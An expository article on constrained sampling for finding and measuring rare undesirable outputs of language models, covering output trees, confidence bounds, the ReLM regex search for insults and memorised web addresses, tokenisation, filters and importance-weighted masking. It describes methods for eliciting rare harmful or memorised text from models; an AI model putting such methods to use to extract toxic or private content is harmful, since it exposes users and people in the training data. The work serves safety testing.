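# Searching trained language models for undesirable outputs by constrained sampling

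## A language model as a distribution that can be searched

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To write an answer, the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. A model that almost always behaves well may still, once in ten thousand answers, print a forbidden word, repeat a phrase endlessly or explain something its developers trained it to withhold.

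Testers can describe many such failures exactly before they begin. They can then draw or list only outputs that contain the failure, or make such outputs more likely, instead of asking the same question repeatedly and waiting for the failure to appear. From this search, they can work out how often the model would produce the failure when sampled normally. This method, called constrained sampling, leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. It works because anyone with access to a language model's probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce any given text.

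### Tokens, outputs and the output tree

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network, called a *forward pass*, takes the prompt and the text written so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model draws a token, appends it and runs again until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for proving bounds on a model's behaviour, measures a search by its number of forward passes because that number does not depend on the hardware.

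The probability of a whole output follows from the product rule. For an output *x* made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, written in reply to a prompt *c*,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The rule is exact, and a single forward pass over an existing text gives all the factors. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence to measure how readily a model gives dangerous chemical advice. They warned that this figure may not match the real chance of getting useful instructions. To find that chance, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the many ways the model can word the same advice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of only 16 tokens, too many to check one by one.

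*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) arranges these sequences as a tree. The root is the empty output, and each branch adds one token and has that token's probability. Each leaf is a complete output, whose probability is the product of the probabilities on the branches leading to it.

In a tree with two levels, we can calculate the probability of a failing output by hand. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second is either X, which is on the tester's blacklist, or Y, which is harmless. The model picks X with probability 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B. The two failing outputs are AX, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and BX, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the total probability of failure is 0.059.

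These figures hold for one way of drawing tokens. Most systems let the operator set a *temperature* T, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the tokens that were already likely. *Greedy decoding* is the extreme case, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so its output is not random.

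| Output | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX (fails) | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| AY | 0.891 | 0.9877 | 1 |
| BX (fails) | 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0 |
| BY | 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0 |
| All failures | 0.059 | 0.0062 | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes the failure almost ten times rarer, and a tester who tries only greedy decoding never sees it. Real models behave similarly. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. A failure probability therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Wadhwa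 and colleagues state that their own guarantees cover only temperature 1.

### The failure test and the constrained distribution

A *failure test* is a fixed rule that returns 1 if an output contains the specified failure and 0 if not. Nazeri and colleagues allow the test to be a blacklist of tokens, a trained classifier, or a human moderator. A test that is a classifier or a language model is usually called a *judge*. Many judges return a score rather than a verdict, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiments gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 could raise the failure probabilities but not reduce them. Wadhwa and colleagues require the test to be deterministic and to depend only on the response, and they state that every guarantee is relative to the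 test. For example, a word missing from the blacklist will never count as a failure, however long the search.

With the test fixed, the *failure probability* for a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs:

$$Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}].$$

The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the small tree, Z = 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059.

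Now suppose a tester wants to see only failures, in the proportions in which the model itself would produce them. That means deleting every output that passes the test and rescaling the rest:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]}{Z}.$$

This is the *constrained distribution*. The numerators sum to the failure probability, Z, so dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It also preserves the ratio between any two failures. In the tree, AX gets 0.009/0.059, or about 15%, and BX gets about 85%. Nine in ten outputs begin with A, but most failures begin with B, so a tester who looked only at outputs beginning with A would misjudge how the model fails.

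The formula is hard to use because Z is a sum over more outputs than anyone can list. In *The rejection sampling algorithm, and how guess-and-check is a special case*, Hoover (2022) describes a simple "guess-and-check" procedure that avoids computing Z. It draws an output from the full distribution, keeps it if it meets the condition, and otherwise tries again. Every output kept is an exact sample from the constrained distribution. Getting each one takes an average of 1/Z draws, which is 17 in the small tree and 10,000 for a failure of probability one in 10,000.

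A softer variant makes failures more likely without requiring every output to be one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of each output by exp(−λφ(*x*)), then rescales by a constant Z(λ). Here φ is any numerical score of the output, and λ sets the strength and direction of the change. If φ is just the failure test (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and λ is negative, the probability of every failing output is multiplied by the same factor before rescaling. A factor of 100 raises the failing share of the small tree from 5.9% to 86%, and larger factors bring the result closer to the constrained distribution. The rescaling constant is no longer the failure probability Z (it is 0.941 + 100 × 0.059 = 6.84 here), but Z can be calculated from it. The softer form also allows φ to be a graded score, such as how hard a text is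 to read, so a search can follow increases in the score before it reaches a failure.

### What random sampling costs

Constrained methods have to beat random sampling, which means drawing outputs from the model as it stands and counting failures. Its cost follows from a short calculation. If each output fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs this to fall to 0.05, which gives

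$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For the small tree that is 50 samples. For a failure with probability one in 10,000 it is 30,000, and for one in a million it is three million. Each sample takes one forward pass per token, so 30,000 answers of 100 tokens take three million passes, all for a single prompt, and will probably turn up only a few failures. Measuring the probability takes even more samples. The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(*np*), so getting it down to 10% requires about a hundred observed failures, or a million samples when *p* is one in 10,000.

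By the same equation, if *n* outputs all pass, then *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does no harm. The constant depends on the confidence level and rises to 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* urges researchers to choose that level deliberately. The true rate may be far below 3/*n*, so the drug-safety guide cautions that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

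When some outputs fail, testers usually use the *Clopper–Pearson interval* to find the range of failure probabilities *p* compatible with the count. Suppose *k* of *n* outputs fail and the tester wants confidence 1 − α. The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which *k* or more failures would have probability α/2, and the upper end is the value at which *k* or fewer would have probability α/2. Because the method uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the interval is often wider than it needs to be.

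With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end, in the form Nazeri and colleagues use, is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence. This is larger than 3/*n* because a two-sided interval reserves half of its permitted error for the lower end.

When failures are scarce, a single one can shift the interval noticeably. After 1,000 clean outputs, the interval runs from 0 to 0.0037. If the next output fails, the upper end jumps to 0.0056 and the lower end rises from zero to 0.000025. Nazeri and colleagues observed jumps of this kind in their own test, and they object that the lower end is uninformative until sampling finds a failure, because it stays at zero until then. Even with ten failures in 10,000 outputs, the interval is wide, running from 0.00048 to 0.0018, nearly a factor of four.

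Errors of this size matter because deployed models answer so many queries. Jones and colleagues compare typical evaluation sets, which contain hundreds to thousands of queries, with deployed systems that process billions a day. A thousand clean outputs rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, and a 0.3% rate would produce three million failures in a billion queries. If the failure rate is one in a million, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and ten million will almost certainly produce one. A tester would need about three million clean samples to rule out a rate that high. Dorman and colleagues point out that safety training makes the problem worse because it pushes bad outputs into the tail of the distribution without removing them, so an estimate from ordinary samples will almost certainly be zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble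 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call direct sampling "highly inefficient" for the same reason.

### Finding, sampling and measuring are separate tasks

A search for failures can have different goals, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers autonomous vehicles and similar machines, distinguishes three goals: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (*falsification*), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For language models, it makes sense to treat the most likely failure as one example among others, and to add the goal of finding a representative set of failures, drawn in their natural proportions, which matters more for text.

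One example is enough to refute a claim that the model never does something. In the small tree, either AX or BX would do. The example's exact probability, which the product rule gives, is also a lower bound on the failure probability. But this bound can be loose. If a search stopped at AX, the bound would be 0.009, while the true failure probability is 0.059. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes a similar criticism of falsification methods in general, which tend to find a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

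A representative set shows what the failures are like, and developers need it to work out a cause or to train the model further. It doesn't show how often the failures occur. A thousand fair draws from the constrained distribution would show AX and BX in a ratio of roughly 15 to 85, and would show the same ratio if both failures were a million times rarer. In a tree this small, a tester could recover Z by dividing the exact probability of AX, 0.009, by its share of the draws. When outputs are a hundred tokens long, the same text hardly ever comes up twice, so the tester can't estimate any output's share.

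Deciding whether to release a model calls for measuring its probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that this covers the other tasks too, since a method that estimates the probability must find failures along the way and can pick out the most likely ones. That is true if the method keeps its failing samples, but a handful of them may be enough for a decent estimate and still far too few to show the range of things that go wrong. Random sampling finds examples of failures in the right proportions and measures their frequency without bias. Its only drawback is the amount of computation it needs, and most faster methods give up one of these properties to reduce it.

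### Chance in the output and chance in the prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, so all the randomness has come from sampling the model's outputs. Users send different prompts, so the choice of prompt is a second source of randomness. Angell and colleagues treat the two as separate axes of safety testing and observe that most existing work varies the prompts but samples only one or a few outputs for each.

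Two models can have the same average failure probability over a set of prompts and still need different tests. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 prompts, the first model fails with probability 0.001 on each prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt and never on the rest. Both average 0.001. Sampling a single prompt a few thousand times will almost certainly expose the first model, but it will miss the second model's fault unless that prompt is the one that always fails. Running all 1,000 prompts once is certain to catch the second model's fault but has a 37% chance of missing the first's.

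Jones and colleagues define three quantities that pull such cases apart, all built on the failure probability *p*ᵢ of each prompt:

- The worst-query risk is the largest *p*ᵢ among the prompts. It is 0.001 for the first model and 1 for the second.
- The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose *p*ᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is zero for the first model and 0.001 for the second.
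- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single answer, or 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). It is 63% for the first model and 100% for the second.

Ten thousand outputs from one prompt give a tight confidence interval, but it covers only that prompt. Similar prompts can behave very differently. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Wadhwa and colleagues handle outputs and prompts separately. They compute bounds for each prompt without sampling, then use a random sample of 300 prompts to put a Clopper–Pearson interval on the fraction of prompts that their tool certifies as risky. The statistical uncertainty in their result therefore comes entirely from the sampling of prompts. The interval applies only to the distribution they drew those prompts from, and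 real users' prompts may follow a different one.

### Why search a finished model

A developer who can specify a failure in advance could also train against it. The standard way is to add a penalty for giving the failure a high probability to the loss, the number that training reduces. Researchers have done this for repetition, among other things. Searching the model after training has two advantages for a tester.

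A penalty changes the model's weights, which may make it worse at other things, and any measurement made afterward applies to the new model rather than the original. Wadhwa and colleagues, who compare the stages of a model's life at which one can seek a guarantee, warn that building safety in through design or training can significantly degrade the model's capabilities. Filters placed around a deployed model avoid this degradation, but they offer no protection once the weights are public, because an adversary can remove the filters. Searching the model before release leaves its weights unchanged, so the results apply to the model that people will run.

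The other is timing, because a developer must choose a penalty before the training run that uses it. Each failure that someone thinks of later, such as outputting an e-mail address from a newly leaked list or using a word that has become a slur, would need another training run, whereas a search needs only another failure test.

Penalties are still useful because searching for bad outputs doesn't fix the model. Nazeri and colleagues suggest feeding the failing outputs they find back into training. They also stress that safety training leaves a small but non-zero probability of bad outputs, so a search is still needed to measure what remains. The more practical obstacle is that methods that work on the output tree need the model's next-token probabilities. The model's developers and anyone with open weights can get these, but an outside tester who can only send prompts to a company's server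 and collect the replies often can't.

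## Searching for listed words with regular expressions

Producing a word from a blacklist is about the simplest failure a tester can specify, and searching for it takes only the model's next-token probabilities. In *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022) present what they call the first query system for such tests. Their program, ReLM, takes a model and a text pattern and returns the texts that match the pattern and that the model can produce. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, mostly on the largest, GPT-2 XL. These models are tiny by current standards and had no safety training, so the results are evidence about the search method but provide little evidence of how often a current model swears.

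### From a pattern to a graph of tokens

ReLM's patterns are *regular expressions*, a notation programmers use for searching text. A vertical bar means "or", an asterisk means any number of repetitions, `[0-9]` stands for any digit and `{3}` for exactly three of them. The expression `My phone number is [0-9]{3} [0-9]{3} [0-9]{4}` matches ten billion sentences. A blacklist can be written as its words joined by vertical bars.

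A textbook algorithm turns any regular expression into a *finite automaton*, which is a graph with a start state, one or more end states and a character on each arrow. A text matches the expression if its characters spell a path from the start state to an end state. For the expression *The*, the graph is a single path with arrows labelled T, h and e.

Language models generate tokens, though, and many tokens are longer than one character. ReLM therefore finds every run of arrows that spells a token in the vocabulary and adds an arrow from the start of the run to its end. GPT-2 has tokens for *The*, *Th* and *he* as well as for the single letters, so the finished token automaton has four paths: The, Th-e, T-he and T-h-e. Building it requires no forward passes.

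ReLM also needs a rule for what the model "can" produce. Under ordinary sampling, nearly every text has a probability above zero, so asking whether the model can print an insult would be pointless. ReLM uses *top-k decoding*, a common setting in which the model draws each token only from the *k* most likely ones. A text counts as producible if each of its tokens is in the top *k* at its position, and ReLM returns the producible texts that match the pattern. In Kuchnik and colleagues' example with *k* = 2, only The and Th-e remain. The cut-off also makes the search much smaller, because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from at each step and removing one token removes every text that continues from it.

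If the deployed model runs without the cut-off, the search can miss text that the model could produce. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures how many of the tokens in human-written text fall outside the top *k* of three GPT-2 models. At *k* = 50, the cut-off would have excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words, but only 2.7% of those in function words such as "the". Insults are content words, and the ReLM experiments on insults used *k* = 40, so they probably could not find some insults that GPT-2 would occasionally produce.

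### Finding the most probable match first

To search the token automaton, ReLM uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. Route lengths add up while probabilities multiply, so ReLM gives each token a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$-\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The shortest path is then the most probable text. The algorithm keeps a list of partial texts ranked by probability, always extends the top one, and returns a match when that match reaches the top.

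In the small tree from the previous section, X was the blacklisted token and the matching pattern is `(A|B)X`. The search goes as follows.

| Forward pass | Text the model reads | Waiting list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | A 0.9, B 0.1 |
| 2 | A | B 0.1, AX 0.009 |
| 3 | B | BX 0.05, AX 0.009 |

BX is now at the top, so the search returns it first and AX second. The search explored A first because it was a likely opening, but AX turned out to be so improbable that the search went back to B. Matches are guaranteed to come out in order of probability because adding tokens to a text can never raise its probability, so nothing lower on the list can lead to a more probable match. Here the pattern has only two matches, and their exact probabilities add up to the full failure probability of 0.059. Random sampling would need 111 outputs on average to produce AX. With a top-k setting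 of *k* = 1 (greedy decoding), the search would find neither match.

The example that needed only three forward passes for the complete answer is a favorable one. Suppose the pattern allows any text before the listed word, and the most probable match has probability *q*. The search must first extend every permitted partial text more probable than *q*. The probabilities of partial texts of one length sum to at most one, so up to 1/*q* of them at each length can be more probable than *q*. For a match of 20 tokens with probability one in a million, the worst case is many millions of forward passes, about as many as random sampling would need. Shortest-path search works best when the tester fixes the text before the word and leaves only a few tokens open.

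### Drawing matches at random

The most probable matches are not representative of all matches, so ReLM has a second mode that draws matches at random. In this mode, the tester can also specify the opening of the text as a pattern, and the mode is designed to give every permitted opening the same chance of being chosen.

Picking uniformly among the arrows at each state would fail to do that. Take a pattern that permits the openings a, b, bb and bbb. Two arrows leave the start, one for each letter, so a uniform choice gives "a" half of the draws and leaves the other half for the remaining three. ReLM instead weights each arrow by the number of complete paths, or *walks*, that go through it. The arrow for a gets weight 1 and the arrow for b gets weight 3, so each opening comes up a quarter of the time. Matrix multiplication gives the counts quickly. If *A* records the number of arrows between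 each pair of states, *s* marks the start state and *f* marks the end states, then the number of walks of length *n* is

$$s^{\top} A^{n} f,$$

and the total is the sum over *n* up to the length limit. The weights make a visible difference. When Kuchnik and colleagues allowed one changed character in an opening of about 20 characters, unweighted draws put 80% of the changes in the first six. After the opening, ReLM draws the rest from the model's probabilities among the tokens the pattern permits, a step that can itself distort the proportions between matches.

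They used this mode to measure gender bias, with the pattern "The man (or woman) was trained in" followed by one of ten fields, and drew 5,000 samples for each gender. With standard tokenisation and a fixed opening, GPT-2 XL associated men with computer science and engineering, and women with medicine and art. By a chi-squared test, the chance of such a difference arising by luck was about 10⁻²²⁹. When they allowed every tokenisation and left the opening free, "art" dominated for both genders and the chance rose to 10⁻¹⁸. This was partly because an unusual split of the word "trained" came up ten times as often as the usual one and made the model more likely to produce words like "artificial", whose first three letters counted as a match for "art".

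A search for a blacklisted word such as "hell" also finds "hello" unless the pattern requires the word to end there. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL's accuracy at supplying the last word of a passage rose from 56.6% to 65% when the pattern required the text to stop after that word.

### One word, many tokenisations

A word of *n* letters can be split into tokens in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways if the vocabulary contains every piece, and a longer text can be split in far more. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. The count varies with the language and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that many Armenian sentences have only one valid tokenisation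 under the tokeniser of Qwen3, a Chinese model family.

A tokeniser normally splits a given text into tokens the same way every time, so the training data contains only this standard tokenisation. Models still give some probability to all the others. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that this happens because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. Kuchnik and colleagues found a non-standard tokenisation in about 3% of GPT-2's unprompted samples and 2% of GPT-2 XL's. The share of non-standard samples grows with sample length. Vieira and colleagues' measurements imply that about 27% of the smallest GPT-2's outputs, cut off at 1,024 tokens, are standard throughout.

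The probability that a model prints a given word is the sum over all the word's tokenisations, so a search restricted to the standard one misses some of it. The missing part is usually small. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues found that leaving out the other tokenisations changed the logarithm of a text's probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for texts with long, complex words. The missing part can be much larger for rare words. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the standard split, Hyp-nop-atu-rist, held 0.04% of the word's probability, while Hyp-no-patu-rist held 99.5%. A tester who searched only for the standard split would underestimate that word's probability by a factor of 2,500.

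The standard tokenisation is probably good enough for measuring how often a model prints a common insult, but risky for an unusual surname or an invented word. Geh and colleagues prove that adding up the probabilities of all the tokenisations of a text is #P-hard, so no known method is fast for every text. The short words on a typical blacklist have few enough tokenisations to list them all.

### Web addresses and the cost of duplicates

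Kuchnik and colleagues compared ReLM with random sampling by searching for memorised web addresses. Models can repeat private material from their training data, such as phone numbers, and web addresses are a convenient stand-in because a tester can check each one by requesting the page. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL the opening `https://www.` and had ReLM list completions that form a valid address, most probable first. For random sampling, they drew 10,000 completions at each of several fixed lengths, from one token to 64.

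ReLM found working, previously unseen addresses 15 times as fast as the best random setting, 16 tokens. Short completions cut addresses off, and with eight tokens or fewer, at most 3% of attempts gave a new working address. With 64 tokens, 25% of attempts did, close to ReLM's 27%, but each attempt took 48 times as long.

Much of the waste came from duplicates. Random sampling returns the most probable addresses repeatedly, and at eight tokens or fewer, more than 90% of the results were repeats. The same happens in the small tree, where random sampling will typically have produced BX five or six times by the time it finds AX. Shortest-path search visits each token sequence once. Repeats are wasteful only when the goal is a list of different failures. Estimating how often a failure happens requires counting them, so the factor of 15 measures the gain in finding addresses, not the work needed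 to estimate a rate.

Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated the experiment with a tenth of the samples and got a factor of about ten. They attribute the difference to the smaller sample. Their results also show that a search without exact duplicates can still return nearly identical addresses. The first three were pinterest.com, the same address with a slash at the end, and the same address followed by "/pin". A search in this order also reaches famous sites first, whereas the addresses that would matter for privacy are likely to be obscure.

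### The insult experiment

Kuchnik and colleagues started their search for insults with real sentences from the first file of The Pile, a public collection of training text. In a few seconds, an ordinary text-search tool found 2,807 sentences there containing any of six strong insults.

The prompted test gave GPT-2 XL the beginning of each sentence, up to the insult, and searched for the insult as the continuation. A prompt counted as a success if the search found at least one match. The baseline search accepted only the exact insult in its standard tokenisation. The wider search accepted every tokenisation and any text within one *edit* of the original (one character added, removed or replaced). In five hours, the wider search covered a little over 150 prompts and succeeded on 91% of them. The baseline succeeded on 37% of the full set, which gives the published improvement of 2.5 times.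 On the prompts the wider search covered, the baseline succeeded on only 27%, which makes the improvement 3.4 times.

Neither factor shows an advantage over random sampling, because both arms of the comparison are searches. The edits also changed the query, since the wider version matched more strings. Some of its matches were insults with a symbol in place of a letter, which any reader would recognise. Others were false positives, such as "She's a witch". Some edits put the first letter of the insult into the preceding text, so the model only had to finish the word. Kuchnik and colleagues describe the false positives as occasional but give no rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if a person checked every match.

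The 91% figure is the share of prompts after which some match was reachable using only top-40 tokens, not the probability of a failure. A token can be in the top 40 with a probability of one in a thousand, and random sampling would produce a match made of three such tokens once in a billion tries.

The unprompted test was harder because GPT-2 XL had to produce the entire sentence. ReLM looked for up to 1,000 versions of each of the 2,807 sentences and found 6,616 in total, 93 times as many per sentence as with exact text and standard tokenisation. Most of these came from edits to long sentences, which have many places to change a character. At least two sentences yielded more than 900 versions each, together over a quarter of the total. Many of the 6,616 token sequences are therefore near-copies rather than separate insults. Kuchnik and colleagues conclude that testing only for verbatim text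 may severely underestimate a model's toxicity. That seems right for whole sentences, since changing a single comma prevents an exact match, but the experiment doesn't show how large the underestimate is. Adamson and Song did not repeat the experiment.

### Longer lists

Real blacklists are longer than six words. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) combines two public lists of offensive words, one with 403 entries and the other with 958, into a single list of 965. General-purpose software for restricting a model's output to a pattern slows down as lists grow because it processes a plain list like any other regular expression.

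In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) get around this with a *trie*, a tree of characters in which words that start with the same letters share a path. Their program matches the model's whole vocabulary against the trie in a single pass and stores the permitted tokens for each position. Preparing a list of 100,000 strings took 67 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for XGrammar, a widely used general tool. Xu and Bouyarmane built the method for jobs such as picking one tool name from a long catalogue, and did not use it to look for failures.

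A tester would gain less from it than a company that serves thousands of requests. XGrammar takes 75 milliseconds to prepare a list of 1,000 strings, as long as several forward passes, and a search makes thousands of passes. The limits of commercial services could matter more to an outside tester. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI accepts at most 1,000 listed values and Google's Gemini fails at around 120.

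Plain lists become unwieldy when they have to include misspellings. A six-letter word has about 330 variants within one edit, counting only the 26 letters, so a list of 965 such words grows to about 320,000 strings. That is three times the largest list Xu and Bouyarmane tried. ReLM adds the edits to the automaton as extra arrows, so the variants don't have to be written out.

### Why not just filter the word out?

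A program that recognises a failure can also be used to block it. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to red-teaming research in general. They argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that searching for bad text has limited value when developers can identify it efficiently in advance, because the developers could filter it from the training data or the outputs. They add that red-teaming papers rarely compare their methods with a simple filter. Because of this objection, their own approach starts without a classifier.

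Regular expressions are enough for a company that runs its model on its own servers and wants to keep six known words out of the answers. A text-search tool that scans 41 gigabytes in seconds can check every answer. If one answer in a thousand contains a listed word, discarding those answers and drawing new ones adds about 0.1% to the company's work.

Once the weights are public, users can remove the output filter, so the model's unfiltered output is what matters. Filtering the training data remains in effect, but like a training penalty, it can't cover words added to the list later.

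Filters also block text they shouldn't, particularly when they have to catch more than exact matches. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. One filter banned every token that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word, which sometimes suppressed harmless words that shared the stem. A second filter checked the stem of each completed word against the list and backtracked to rewrite any that matched. This avoided the needless bans but took more computation. Antislop, a sampler that backtracks similarly to remove overused phrases, also slows generation.

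Taboo is an extreme case, since the smaller of the two models used a forbidden or related word, or gave away the answer, in 66% of its descriptions when it hadn't been told the rules. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) goes further and blocks the model's preferred token at the start of each word. The blocking took almost no time, but answers to maths problems became about 1.4 times as long. A filter for rare insults would intervene far less often and add far less overhead. Its main drawback is false alarms. If a filter wrongly blocks one clean answer in 10,000, and the model prints a listed word once in a million answers, the filter makes a hundred mistakes for every word it catches. Whether that is worth it depends on the failure probability, which the filter's owner has to estimate.

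Altered spellings are a weaker reply to Casper and colleagues than they first appear. An exact filter misses an insult with an asterisk in it, and ReLM found many of these, but a tester who can add one-character edits to a query can add them to a filter just as easily. False matches do more harm in a filter, though. When a search returns "She's a witch", a tester can ignore it, whereas a filter with the same rule withholds the sentence from a user. A search can also show which altered spellings the model is likely to produce, so that the filter needs to cover only those. The filter has to check the printed text, because banning only the standard token sequence for a word lets its other tokenisations through.

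The best reason to search for a word that one could filter is to measure how likely the model is to produce it. After a fixed prompt, a tester can compute the exact probability that a listed word comes next by adding up the probabilities of its tokenisations, which takes a few dozen forward passes for a short list. Doing the same calculation on two versions of a model shows whether safety training made the word less likely, even when it is too rare to turn up in a sample. A filter's log would eventually show a change in the rate too, but only after release, and only for words common enough to appear in it. The ReLM insult experiment counted reachable matches but did not add up their probabilities.

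## Drawing fair samples when the failure is forced

When a listed word may appear anywhere in a long answer, too many different texts can come before it for a tester to add up all their probabilities, so the tester has to sample the failures instead. The standard method is *local masking*, which ReLM uses in its random mode. Before each token, a program finds the tokens that would make the required text impossible, sets their probabilities to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one and draws from them. The outputs contain the failure, but particular failures appear more or less often than they would among the failures the model produces without masking.

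### How masking distorts the sample

In the small tree, the tester wants only outputs that contain X. X can follow either A or B, so the mask removes nothing at the first step, and A still comes up nine times in ten. At the second step the mask removes Y, so X gets all the probability whichever token came first.

| Output | Probability under the model | Share under local masking | Share in the constrained distribution |
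|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.009 | 90% | 15% |
| BX | 0.05 | 10% | 85% |

About ninety of a hundred masked samples would be AX, so a tester would conclude that the model fails mainly after A, although most of its failures come after B. Developers who retrained the model on these samples would mostly be correcting the rarer failure.

Rescaling after masking biases the samples because, when only one token is permitted, its probability becomes 1 whether it was 0.01 or 0.5 before. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of three binary digits, all equally likely, that must contain exactly one 1. Each of the three permitted strings should come up a third of the time. Masking instead produces 100 half of the time and the other two a quarter each, because it draws the first digit without regard to how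 many permitted strings begin with it. In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one of 17 equally likely strings comes up in half of the draws.

A mask can also delay the failure until near the end of the output. If a listed word must appear somewhere, any unfinished text can still meet the requirement, so the mask removes nothing until the length limit is near and then forces the word in wherever the text has got to. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives an example in which the output had to contain "uses" on both sides of "and". The masked model finished an ordinary sentence, wrote "end" 46 times and added "and uses" close to the limit. Many masking programs ignore the limit, so the required text may never appear. When Dang and colleagues required function calls in JSON, a common data format, about 5% of the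 outputs from an ordinary mask did not meet the requirement.

### Correcting the samples with weights

A tester can keep the masked samples and correct for the distortion afterwards. Write *s*ᵢ for the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at step *i*. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by *s*ᵢ, so it produces a failing output *x* with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_i s_i}.$$

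The *importance weight* of an output is its probability under the model divided by its probability under the distribution that the tester actually sampled from (the *proposal distribution*):

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_i s_i.$$

The program already computes every *s*ᵢ to rescale, so finding the weight takes no extra work. For AX, the mask permitted every token at the first step and tokens with a total probability of 0.01 at the second, so the weight is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. For BX, it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

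The average weight of the masked samples is an estimate of the failure probability, because the proposal's probability cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)] = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} p(x) = Z.$$

In the tree, this is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, exactly the failure probability. An output that reaches the length limit without failing counts as zero. The derivation works for any proposal, including an altered copy of the target model, as long as it can produce every failing output.

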